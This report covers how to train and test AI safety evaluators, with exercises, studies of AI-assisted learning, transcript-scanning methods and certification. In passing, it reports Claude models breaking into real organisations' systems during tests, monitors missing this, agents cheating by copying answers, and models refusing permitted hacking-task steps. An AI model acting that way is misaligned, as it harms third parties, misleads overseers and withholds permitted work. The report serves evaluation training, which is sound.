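| Fault | Evidence | Effect on the conclusion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken scorer | Five transcripts contain the right answer but scored zero | The model solved 8 of 20 tasks (40%), not 3 | Fix the scorer, rerun it on all 20 transcripts and check some by hand |
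| Missing baseline | The report gives no results for an earlier model on these tasks | Nothing supports the claim that earlier models were more capable | Test an earlier model on the same tasks with the same settings |
| Too few runs | The model had one attempt at each task | A single failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task | Run each task several times and report how often the model succeeds |

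The last fault is easy to underestimate. A model that succeeds at a task three times in ten will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but five in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But repeated attempts don't replace a larger set of tasks. Even with the scorer fixed, a score of 8 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 62% as an estimate of the success rate on similar tasks.

Trainees also rewrite the conclusion and can earn up to three more points, one each for giving the corrected score, treating it as a lower bound, and making no claim about earlier models or overall risk. They lose a point for each false alarm. The case includes switched-off safety filters to see whether trainees wrongly flag them, since switching them off is normal in this kind of test.

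Suppose a trainee writes:

> Five correct answers were marked wrong, so I changed the score to 8 out of 20. The sample is small. The test was unrealistic because the filters were off. The model is more capable than the report suggests, but still less capable than earlier models.

The trainee gets two points for the evidence and effect of the broken scorer, but none for the repair, because they corrected the number and left the program broken. On the Navy's five-point scale, a repair that relieved the symptom without solving the problem scored only two. "The sample is small" earns nothing because it fits almost any evaluation and doesn't mention the single attempts. The trainee loses a point for the filters and gains one for the corrected score in the conclusion, for a total of 2 out of 12.

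The instructor should go through this straight away with the transcripts open and ask, "Which earlier model, and what did it score on these tasks?" A few weeks later the trainee could review a biology test with a different mix of faults, and then one with no faults. A second instructor should mark some of the answers separately. In the Navy tests, three examiners scored each repair and rarely differed by more than one point.

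Seeded cases are limited to the faults instructors have thought of. Before the incident of summer 2026, few courses would have included a case in which an agent reads messages left by earlier agents. Past incidents and near misses are a good source of new cases, and institutes that publish them help train staff at other organisations.

### How red-teamers learn

There is little research on how red-teamers become good at their work. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail. The paper describes the work as manual, experimental and heavily dependent on other people. This suggests that red-teamers learn largely by trying things and comparing notes, but interviews with people who already do the work can't show which experiences made them good at it.

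Red-teamers get quicker feedback than other evaluators because they see at once how the model responds, but it is less clear whether the response counts as a success. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make models behave badly, and reviewers often disagreed about which had worked. An alarming answer about chemistry may be wrong or useless, and only a chemist can tell. A trainee who counts every alarming answer as a success is practising how to get answers that sound dangerous, whether or not they are.

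Courses could have red-teamers write down what they expect before each attempt, work in pairs, and take their results to a subject expert the same day. If they practised on models with planted weaknesses, they could also find out what they had missed. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this produces better red-teamers than the same number of hours of unguided practice, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

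## AI assistants in training and on the job

An AI assistant can give every trainee hints, worked examples and feedback within seconds, which few instructors could do for a whole class. It can also do the exercise for them. For example, a trainee whose sandbox won't start can paste the error message into a chatbot and copy back the corrected settings. They finish sooner, but they miss the practice the exercise was meant to give them in recalling how the settings work, searching for the fault and testing a guess.

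Good work during practice is therefore a poor sign of learning when trainees have an assistant. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask for AI help partway through. Once the help was gone, those who had used it got 3.42 items right a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, a problem that randomised experiments avoid.

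### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an evaluator's work. It involved 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

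Engineers who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (*d* = 0.74). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, and Anthropic, which published an account of the study, suspects that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

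The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
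| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the engineers who had no AI. Asking for explanations seems to have preserved learning without adding much to it. However, better engineers may simply ask better questions, and Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, points out that the top score comes from two people. It also objects that a 35-minute tutorial is too short to show much about skill, and that the quiz left out writing code, where AI helps most. That omission matters less for evaluators, who mainly need to notice when a scoring program is wrong. The quiz came minutes after the task, so nobody knows how the groups would have compared six months later.

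### Pupils with a chatbot and students with a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had instructions to withhold answers and give hints that teachers had written. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving assistant did 127% better.

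In a later exam taken without AI, the ordinary chatbot group did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as those pupils. Withholding answers removed the harm, but the tutor group's 127% improvement in practice produced no extra learning.

Another AI tutor did produce extra learning. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student studied one topic with the tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. The students' median learning gain was about twice as large with the tutor, and they spent less time.

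The tutor had much more guidance than an ordinary chatbot. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Kestin gave it the class's activities and feedback notes, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Like the Navy's Digital Tutor, it depended on material from experienced teachers. The trial can't separate the effects of that material from those of working alone at one's own pace. The students also took the tests straight after each lesson. In surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four small studies and found only a slight advantage for AI tutors over human experts, with low certainty.

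### What remains after a week or more

Newer experiments don't support a general claim that AI harms learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, with some randomly allowed to use AI. Those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The later gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068), and cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, since more students in the AI group broke the test's rules. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

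Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials that compared the unaided test scores of students who had and had not used AI. The average gain from AI was 0.19 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of the trials used specially designed tutors, and very few tested students again after a delay. One that did, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, taught 69 young beginners to program. Those with AI did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, no better on an immediate unaided test, and perhaps 0.41 better a week later.

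The results are worse when people can get answers without effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems with or without a chatbot that would supply a solution if they typed "answer?". After the chatbot was removed without warning, people who had used it did worse on three further problems and skipped more of them, although wrong answers carried no penalty. An evaluator who gives up on a puzzling transcript when the assistant fails would be a liability, but the study tested people immediately and did not measure lasting habits.

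The longer-term evidence comes from comparisons without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics problems that AI could easily solve with problems that it couldn't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students' odds of correctly answering the AI-solvable problems in supervised tests fell by 25% relative to the others (confidence interval 2% to 44%). AI use during homework is a plausible cause, but the researchers inferred it from this pattern. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because records of AI use don't show what people can do without it.

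### Who does the thinking

Most of these results fit the explanation that AI helps when it makes a trainee's own thinking more productive, and harms learning when it replaces thinking the trainee will later have to do alone. Contractor and Reyes read students' conversations with ChatGPT and found that 9% of those who used it had used it only to do the work for them. Those students' first essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later scored 0.14 below. Students who had used ChatGPT only for explanations and feedback kept a modest lead on the tests. The 9% were fewer than ten people, and they chose how to use ChatGPT, so the comparison is only suggestive.

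Better evidence comes from six experiments, gathered by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, steering people towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, by Bassner and colleagues, students learning Java did better on an exercise when they had either an AI tutor with guardrails or ordinary ChatGPT, but they learned no more than students without AI.

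In the other exception, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't improve their exam results, which suggests that written advice alone may not solve the problem. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) likewise found that brief instruction improved how programming students prompted AI, but better prompts don't guarantee better learning. A course organiser would do better to set up the assistant to withhold answers, or to switch it off for some exercises, than to rely on trainees' restraint.

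Experience may also affect how much people learn from AI assistants. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers presumably know enough to notice why a draft is good or bad. An experienced engineer could therefore learn something from an assistant that teaches very little to an official new to programming.

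### What evaluators now delegate

Evaluators use AI to run tests as well as to get help. Anthropic has released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, that automate much of the work of testing how models behave. Anthropic explains that researchers using Petri describe in ordinary language what they want to investigate. An AI agent then plans and holds conversations with the model under test, and another model scores the transcripts. AISI has used Petri in its research. With Bloom, researchers specify a behaviour, and AI agents write the scenarios, run them and score the results.

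AI now does some of the engineering as well. In July 2026 AISI reported using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, which can leave a test machine open to the internet.

Reading transcripts is the clearest case of work that people can no longer do alone. A 2025 case study, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, many of which would fill dozens of printed pages. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, judged it infeasible to read every transcript by hand and built a system of AI reviewers to look for cheating. In 2026, after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged.

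### What still needs a person

The same investigation shows how AI reviewers can fail. Anthropic's first search, which AI agents carried out on about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the most serious break-in because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated.

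People made a similar mistake. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and admitted that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers changed their view partly by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with the evidence altered. When they made it clearer that the target was real, one model mostly carried on attacking. A course should try to teach the kind of judgement it took to doubt the first explanation and think of that experiment.

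*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff from AISI, CAISI and METR, sets out how evaluators can divide the work between people and AI reviewers, or "scanners". People decide what question to ask, read a varied sample of transcripts and define what the scanner should look for. They also label some transcripts themselves to check the scanner's accuracy. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, lose track of long transcripts, favour output from similar models, or start doing the task they are supposed to grade.

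In the guide's main example, a model scored unexpectedly low on hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the model refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals because models phrased them differently. The researchers then defined four levels of refusal for an AI scanner. The scanner could apply those definitions to hundreds of transcripts, but people had to notice the problem first.

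People still make other decisions, because those depend on how the result will be used. AI can advise on whether a test resembles the threat or whether an agent should have internet access, but a government still needs someone who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

### Basics first, or direction and checking

People who draw lessons for training from this tend to favour one of two approaches. Some would teach the basics without AI, because a supervisor has to be able to catch the assistant's errors. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well. The debugging result supports this position, since supervisors have to debug AI-written code when it fails. The case of the monitor that accepted the simulation story also supports it, because the errors that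 reach a supervisor are disproportionately those that AI has already missed.

Others would train people mainly to direct AI and check its work, because few evaluators will ever again read thousands of transcripts by hand or write a scoring program from scratch. They argue that time spent on those tasks leaves less for writing definitions, choosing samples and testing scanners, and that people can only learn to supervise AI by supervising it. Even Anthropic, in its account of the programming trial, says that remembering syntax will matter less than designing systems.

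Checking may also be teachable as a separate skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial used trained athletes. Someone who learns to ask whether the people in a study match those in the claim can apply that rule to any topic. An evaluator could use it to ask whether a test's tasks match the threat. The paper proposes measuring learning by how well people judge new claims months later without AI, but the theory has so far been tested only in a computer simulation.

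The two positions have broadly similar goals but disagree about which basics a checker needs. Having read enough transcripts to know how an agent cheats probably helps a great deal in catching misleading results, whereas memorising Inspect's commands helps little. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned trainee evaluators to learn by doing the work by hand or by supervising AI, so how much of each to include is a matter of judgement.

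### When to switch the assistant on

A workable rule is that trainees should do a task without AI until they can do it correctly on a new case, then do it with AI and check the result. While they are still learning, they can ask the AI for hints and explanations after writing down their own attempt. The rule applies only to skills they will need for checking the AI's results. For syntax, formatting and other work where mistakes are obvious, they can use AI from the first day.

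Trainees learning to read transcripts might work through annotated examples, then judge several transcripts alone, citing the lines that support each verdict. They would ask an assistant what they had missed only after making their own judgments. Once they were reliably right, they would write instructions for an AI scanner and run it on 200 new transcripts.

Suppose the scanner flags 20 transcripts for cheating, and the trainee reads them all and confirms 15, so 75% of the flags are correct. The trainee then reads 30 of the 180 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and finds cheating in three. That suggests the scanner missed about 18 cases (3 ÷ 30 × 180) and caught only 15 of roughly 33, or 45%. The estimate is rough, because finding three cases in a sample of 30 is compatible with anything from about 4 to 48 missed cases. Checking only the flagged transcripts would not have revealed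 any of the missed cases, which is why Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling the unflagged ones too. Ideally, the person labelling the transcripts doesn't know which ones the scanner flagged.

The advice to use AI for explanations instead of answers has moderately good support from four of the six steering experiments and the programmers' results. The debugging gap and the evidence on patent lawyers also suggest, as a reasonable inference, that people should have to try a task without AI before delegating it, but no trial has tested this on evaluators. There is also no good evidence on how long the benefit would last.

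Evidence for making trainees try first is mixed. Harvard's successful tutor encouraged students to do so. But in another trial that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, Fischer and colleagues found that economics students gained 0.34 standard deviations when an AI tutor was available throughout, and a statistically insignificant 0.13 when they had to read alone for ten minutes first. Reading alone is different from attempting a problem, but the result is a reason to keep the unaided attempt short when the material is new. Ten minutes on a broken sandbox is probably enough before a trainee may ask for a hint.

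## Testing whether a skill has been learned and kept

Course organisers need to know whether trainees can do the work, and whether they will still be able to do it when they start a job. People are poor judges of their own skill, so asking trainees is easy but unreliable. A performance test, in which trainees do the task and markers score the result, gives much better evidence. It would also let researchers compare bootcamps with part-time programmes, although a fair comparison needs far more trainees than one or two courses can supply.

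### Four kinds of evidence

A course can collect evidence of satisfaction (whether trainees liked it), self-rated skill (how good they think they are), performance at the end, and performance on new cases some months later. These can disagree even for one person. Suppose Ruth, an invented police analyst, takes a five-week bootcamp:

| Evidence | When | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Last day | 9 out of 10 |
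| Self-rated skill at checking evaluations | Last day | 6 out of 7 |
| Performance test (pass mark 21) | Last day | 25 out of 30 |
| Performance test on new cases (pass mark 21) | Six months later | 16 out of 30 |

Ruth liked the instructors, and by the last week the exercises felt easy. The last-day test used hacking transcripts much like the ones she had read that week. Six months later, the new transcripts came from a biology test, and she no longer thought to check whether a tool had crashed. An organiser who knew only how she felt about the instructors and exercises, and how she did on the last-day test, would conclude that the course had prepared her for the job.

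The delayed test matters most, but the organiser also needs the last-day result. Without it, a score of 16 could mean either that Ruth had forgotten the material or that she had never learned it, and those problems need different solutions. Participant surveys like ARENA's can supply only the first two kinds of evidence.

### How well people judge their own skill

Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, combined studies of how people rate their own knowledge after education or workplace training. The ratings were only moderately related to what people had learned, and more closely related to how motivated and satisfied they felt. Ruth's 6 out of 7 may therefore partly reflect the same feelings as her 9 out of 10. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies had still treated self-ratings as evidence of learning. The analysis covered 41,237 learners, according to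 a commentary by Armstrong and Fukami, also called *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*. Three-quarters of the learners were university students and about a fifth were employees.

Working professionals don't seem to judge their own skill much better. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one. In several studies, the self-ratings of the least skilled or the most confident doctors were the least accurate.

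One of these studies used a task quite close to an evaluator's. Stern and colleagues asked 62 hospital doctors in training to rate their ability to appraise research, then had them appraise a journal article that experts had already reviewed. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Leopold and colleagues had 93 clinicians inject a simulated knee, and the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25). But the studies were mostly small, with uneven methods, and seven of the comparisons did show a positive relationship. For example, doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at it.

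Self-ratings are more accurate in some fields. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a correlation of 0.47 between the two across 67 studies, perhaps because people who speak a foreign language find out quickly whether others understand them. Evaluators rarely get such clear feedback. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, employees' ratings of their own work correlated at only 0.22 with their supervisors' ratings, though supervisors also misjudge work.

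Attempts to train people to judge themselves better have had mixed results. In Leopold's study, a course improved self-assessment only marginally. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues randomly assigned 69 trainee family doctors to diagnose 12 difficult cases with or without seeing the right answer after each one. The doctors were right about 42% of the time and overconfident on average. Seeing the answers didn't bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, and it made them less sure of the diagnoses they had got right. An earlier experiment with easier cases had found a benefit, but Kuhn and colleagues suggest that its participants may simply have learned that they were usually right.

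In *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, anaesthesia trainees went through the same simulated emergency four times, with a debriefing after each. They overestimated their improvement the first two times but not the last two. Because the scenario was always the same, the result may not carry over to new problems. In *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, counsellors who had six monthly supervision sessions based on objective scores rated themselves no more accurately than counsellors in ordinary group supervision.

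The supervisors in that study never compared the counsellors' self-ratings with their scores, which may explain the failure. Armstrong and Fukami say that self-ratings match learning best when people practise rating themselves and find out how accurate their ratings were. People also predict what they will remember more accurately if they wait a while after studying. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues report in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) that these predictions have a correlation of 0.42 with later performance when made straight after studying, and 0.75 when made after a delay. Warning people about their biases often isn't enough to remove them.

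Courses could ask trainees to predict their score on each part of a test and then show them how far off they were. This is worth doing because evaluators need to know when to ask a colleague for help. But self-ratings shouldn't be used to decide who is ready to work or whether a course was any good.

### A performance test for evaluators

A useful test would have trainees do a small version of the job on cases with planted faults. This one takes three hours:

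| Task | What trainees get | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run (45 minutes, without AI) | The network settings, agent's instructions and monitoring plan for a cyber test | The test machine can reach a public software repository; nobody on duty overnight can stop the runs |
| Check the scores (75 minutes, without AI) | 12 transcripts with automatic scores | One agent copied the answer from a leftover file; one tool crashed at the start; one agent refused a step, and the scorer recorded this as inability |
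| Correct the report (60 minutes, with AI) | A draft comparing two models, with the data | The models had different computing budgets; the team tuned one model on the tasks it later scored; the draft treats a failure as proof of safety |

The eight faults here are worth 24 points, scored the same way as the three planted in the hacking report. Trainees also write a one-page summary for a minister, which earns up to six more points, bringing the total to 30, for giving the right result, its uncertainty and what the test can't show. The transcripts should include an agent that solves a task by an odd but legitimate route, to check whether trainees raise false alarms.

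The scoring guide needs to be specific enough for someone unfamiliar with the test to use. For the crashed tool, it should list the transcript and error message that trainees must cite and the repairs that markers will accept. If someone finds a real fault that the test's authors didn't plant, the organisers should add it to the guide and mark everyone's answers again.

Five experienced evaluators could set the pass mark by estimating, for each point in the guide, the chance that somebody only just competent would earn it. If their totals average 20.6, the pass mark is 21. Examiners in medicine and other professions use this approach, known as the Angoff method. The organisers should then try the test on working evaluators, because if half of them fail, something is wrong with the test or the pass mark. Trainees should also have to find both faults in the first task, whatever their total,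 because good statistical work doesn't make up for giving an agent a route to real people.

#### Whether the markers agree

Two people should mark each paper separately, without knowing whose it is or which course the trainee took. Suppose they mark 40 papers, each passes 27, and they agree on 34 of the results. If each had chosen 27 papers to pass at random, they would have agreed on about 22.5. The markers therefore reached 11.5 of the 17.5 possible agreements beyond chance, or 66%, a figure statisticians call kappa. A kappa of 0.66 is respectable, but six trainees' results would still depend on who marked their paper.

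Courses could copy the marking procedure that Kuhn and colleagues used. Two experienced doctors, who didn't know which group each trainee was in, scored every diagnosis 0, 0.5 or 1. They agreed almost perfectly (0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) and settled the remaining differences by discussion. A diagnosis is easier to mark than a proposed repair, so evaluation courses should expect lower agreement. Markers should record their scores before discussing them, or the agreement will look better than it was.

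#### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people draw from them. Agreement between markers isn't enough. Markers could agree perfectly on a quiz about Inspect's commands, and the scores would still be poor evidence that someone can spot a misleading result.

To check the test's validity, organisers can ask working evaluators whether the tasks resemble their own work and what is missing. They can also check whether experienced people score higher than beginners. The most convincing check would be to see whether high scorers later do better evaluations, though this takes years and somebody has to judge those evaluations. The test above doesn't cover choosing which threats matter or eliciting a model's best performance. Eight faults are also too few to separate a trainee who scores 21 points from one who scores 20, so people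 close to the pass mark should get a second set of cases.

#### Six months later

The delayed test should be a parallel version of the first, with the same structure and difficulty but different cases. For example, the agent might have access to a laboratory's ordering system instead of a software repository. Trainees should get the current software and a short guide to what has changed, so that the test doesn't mainly measure whether they remember an old menu.

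Writing two equally difficult versions of a test is hard, but organisers can correct for a difference by giving half the trainees version A first and the other half version B. Suppose the A-first group falls from 24 points to 17, while the B-first group falls from 21 to 20. Version B is evidently about three points harder, and the average loss is (7 + 1) ÷ 2, or four points.

Organisers should try hard to get every graduate back for the follow-up test, paying them if necessary, because those who don't return may well be the ones who have forgotten most. They should report results from the first task separately, since people begin to relearn as soon as they start. A graduate who fails could have a few days of practice and another attempt before anyone decides that the training has been lost.

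### How many trainees a fair comparison needs

Researchers could use this test to find out whether bootcamps or part-time programmes produce more lasting skill. They would have to decide in advance how small a difference they wanted to be able to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want at least an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

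*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference between formats (*d*) | People in each format | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.26 | 232 | 464 |

The top row shows the difference a researcher could detect with one bootcamp cohort and one part-time cohort of 26 people each. A difference of 0.78 would be very large, given that spreading problems out across a whole mathematics course gained students about 0.24. The bottom row uses the benefit family doctors got from repeated questions, as measured by reworded versions a year later. The difference between two well-designed formats could easily be smaller than that benefit.

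A comparison of two cohorts of 26 would miss a true difference of 0.5 more than half the time. It would detect a true difference of 0.26 only about 15% of the time, and would then overestimate it, because with so few people a difference has to reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant. If the cohorts showed no difference, the confidence interval would run from about −0.54 to 0.54, so either format could still be moderately better.

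#### Randomising applicants

Comparing graduates of existing courses would be misleading even with thousands of people, because those who can take five weeks off differ from those who study in the evenings. Researchers should instead ask applicants whether they could attend either format, then randomly assign those who say yes. This makes the comparison fair, but the result might not apply to people with less flexible schedules, including the many serving officials who couldn't take part.

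Both formats would need the same material and number of teaching hours. Each person should take the delayed test six months after their own last session. Researchers should also try to test everyone they assigned, including dropouts, because a format that drives away its weaker trainees would otherwise look better than it is. If a fifth of people still don't take the test, the trial needs to start with 79 in each format to finish with 63.

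#### Pooling cohorts

No single course is likely to have enough people, so organisers would have to combine several intakes, or several organisations would have to use the same test. They should randomise within every intake, because if all the bootcamps ran in 2027 and all the part-time programmes in 2028, changes in the models and tools would distort the comparison.

A trial that pools cohorts needs more people than the simple formula gives, because trainees in one cohort share instructors and help each other, so their results aren't fully independent. If 5% of the variation in scores comes from the cohort a person was in, and each cohort has 26 people, the trial needs 1 + 25 × 0.05 = 2.25 times as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.5 then takes about 142 people in each format instead of 63, or five to six cohorts of each. Testing people before the course reduces the number needed,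 because researchers can allow for what they already knew. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the final ones, the number needed in each format, before adjusting for cohorts, falls by 36%, from 63 to about 40.

A smaller experiment could compare timetables within one course, although it wouldn't compare bootcamps with part-time programmes. Each trainee would cover some topics all at once and return to others a few weeks later, with the topics assigned at random. Because each trainee provides their own comparison, about 32 people might be enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, if scores on the two sets of topics have a correlation of 0.5. A single organiser could run the experiment in a year.

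### Certificates and the UK's planned profession

Certification, in which a trusted body confirms that a person has reached a stated standard, could save employers from each having to design their own test. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that existing certificates in AI assurance are of uncertain quality, and that no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation body issues one. Firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

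In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to help create a recognised profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the members include the national standards and accreditation bodies. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists its tasks for the first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance work requires
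- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people
- requirements for the information that assurers need from the companies they check
- recommendations on data standards and on making the UK's framework work with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should develop, including whether to certify people or only register them.

The consortium doesn't seem to have published a finished framework yet. techUK, the technology trade association, planned to test an "emerging" version against practitioners' experience at a September event, according to the event's programme, *One year on* (2026). On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) still described the work on the profession as continuing and called for flexible routes to certification.

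The framework may also be of limited use to governments that test frontier models, because AI assurance covers more than testing these models. It includes checking whether a bank's lending software is biased or a hospital has followed the right procedures, and DSIT suggested starting certification with AI auditing. The first-year tasks don't include a performance test. A framework can include recognising an invalid result as a skill evaluators should have, but somebody still has to write the transcripts and scoring guide to test it.

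The best argument for certification is that many people who hire evaluators can't judge their skills. A certificate would also give courses a common target and let graduates prove what they can do without a famous employer on their CV. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, compares AI assurance with medicine and law, where society introduced qualifications and oversight after seeing the harm that untested experts could do. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports Logan's figure that four in five BCS members want recognised ethical training or certification in AI. The figure shows demand among people who might benefit from a certificate, but it doesn't measure whether certified people do better work.

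The main objection is that certification could freeze a practice that is still changing quickly. DSIT warned that certifying firms' processes might imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make methods harder to update. A certificate for individuals could have the same effect if it tested them on approved methods. If examiners had written a containment test in 2025, they might well have marked down a candidate who objected to open internet access. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance and found similar worries. Some said that standards already restrict what they can examine, and the interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates.

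Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would let examiners update one without rewriting the rest. A track for frontier-model evaluators could test statistics and experimental design at length, since these change slowly, and use new containment cases every year. The certificate could also expire after a year or two unless the holder passed a parallel version of the test. Retesting would guard against forgetting and outdated practice, but examiners would need a steady supply of new cases and experienced evaluators to mark them, who are already scarce.

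## Intensive bootcamps

ARENA seems to have published more about how it teaches AI evaluation than any other bootcamp. Its reports describe able people who enjoy their weeks in London and leave far more confident than they arrived. The organisers measured this with surveys at the start and on the last day, but they have reported no scored test of what participants can do, either then or months later. The most direct evidence on whether short, intensive courses build lasting skills comes from PhD students in biology, and it is discouraging, though weaker than it first looks.

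### How a bootcamp is meant to work

People might learn faster in a bootcamp than alone partly because the organisers choose who comes. ARENA 8.0, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, had 571 applications. ARENA used a coding test and an interview to look for people who were skilled in Python and likely to go on to work in AI safety. It selected 35 people (its report also gives the number of offers as 30), but eight couldn't come, so 27 started. Of the 26 who finished, twelve had a PhD or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. A class like this can start with hard material, but its results are poor evidence of how an official who has never programmed would do.

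Bootcamps also keep participants' time free for study. ARENA pays no wage, but it covers travel, housing and meals so that participants can concentrate on the course. ARENA recorded average daily attendance of 96% in its spring 2025 course.

Participants do most of the exercises in pairs, writing code together. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form that asks, among other things, how the pairing went, and an algorithm uses the answers to match people who work well together. Many participants in the 2026 summer course called pair work the most valuable part, but opinions differed more on this than on anything else. A fast partner, like an AI assistant, can leave a slower participant with little thinking to do.

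A pair that gets stuck can message a teaching assistant on Slack and get an explanation while they still remember what they were trying to do. Someone studying alone in the evening might lose the whole session to the same problem. Participants commented more warmly on the teaching than on any other part of the course, and several singled out this way of getting help.

Finally, bootcamps can put participants in contact with people who already do the work. ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office where participants have lunch with researchers from other organisations and hear talks by staff from AISI, Apollo Research and elsewhere. Of the 26 participants, 21 rated the value of being there at 10 out of 10, although some found the office too crowded and noisy to concentrate.

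### Five weeks in London

ARENA 8.0 gave each subject a week. Participants rated their own skill before and after the course, from 1 for a complete beginner to 10 for a complete expert. They also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same standard alone:

| Week in 2026 | Subject | Average self-rating, before and after | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
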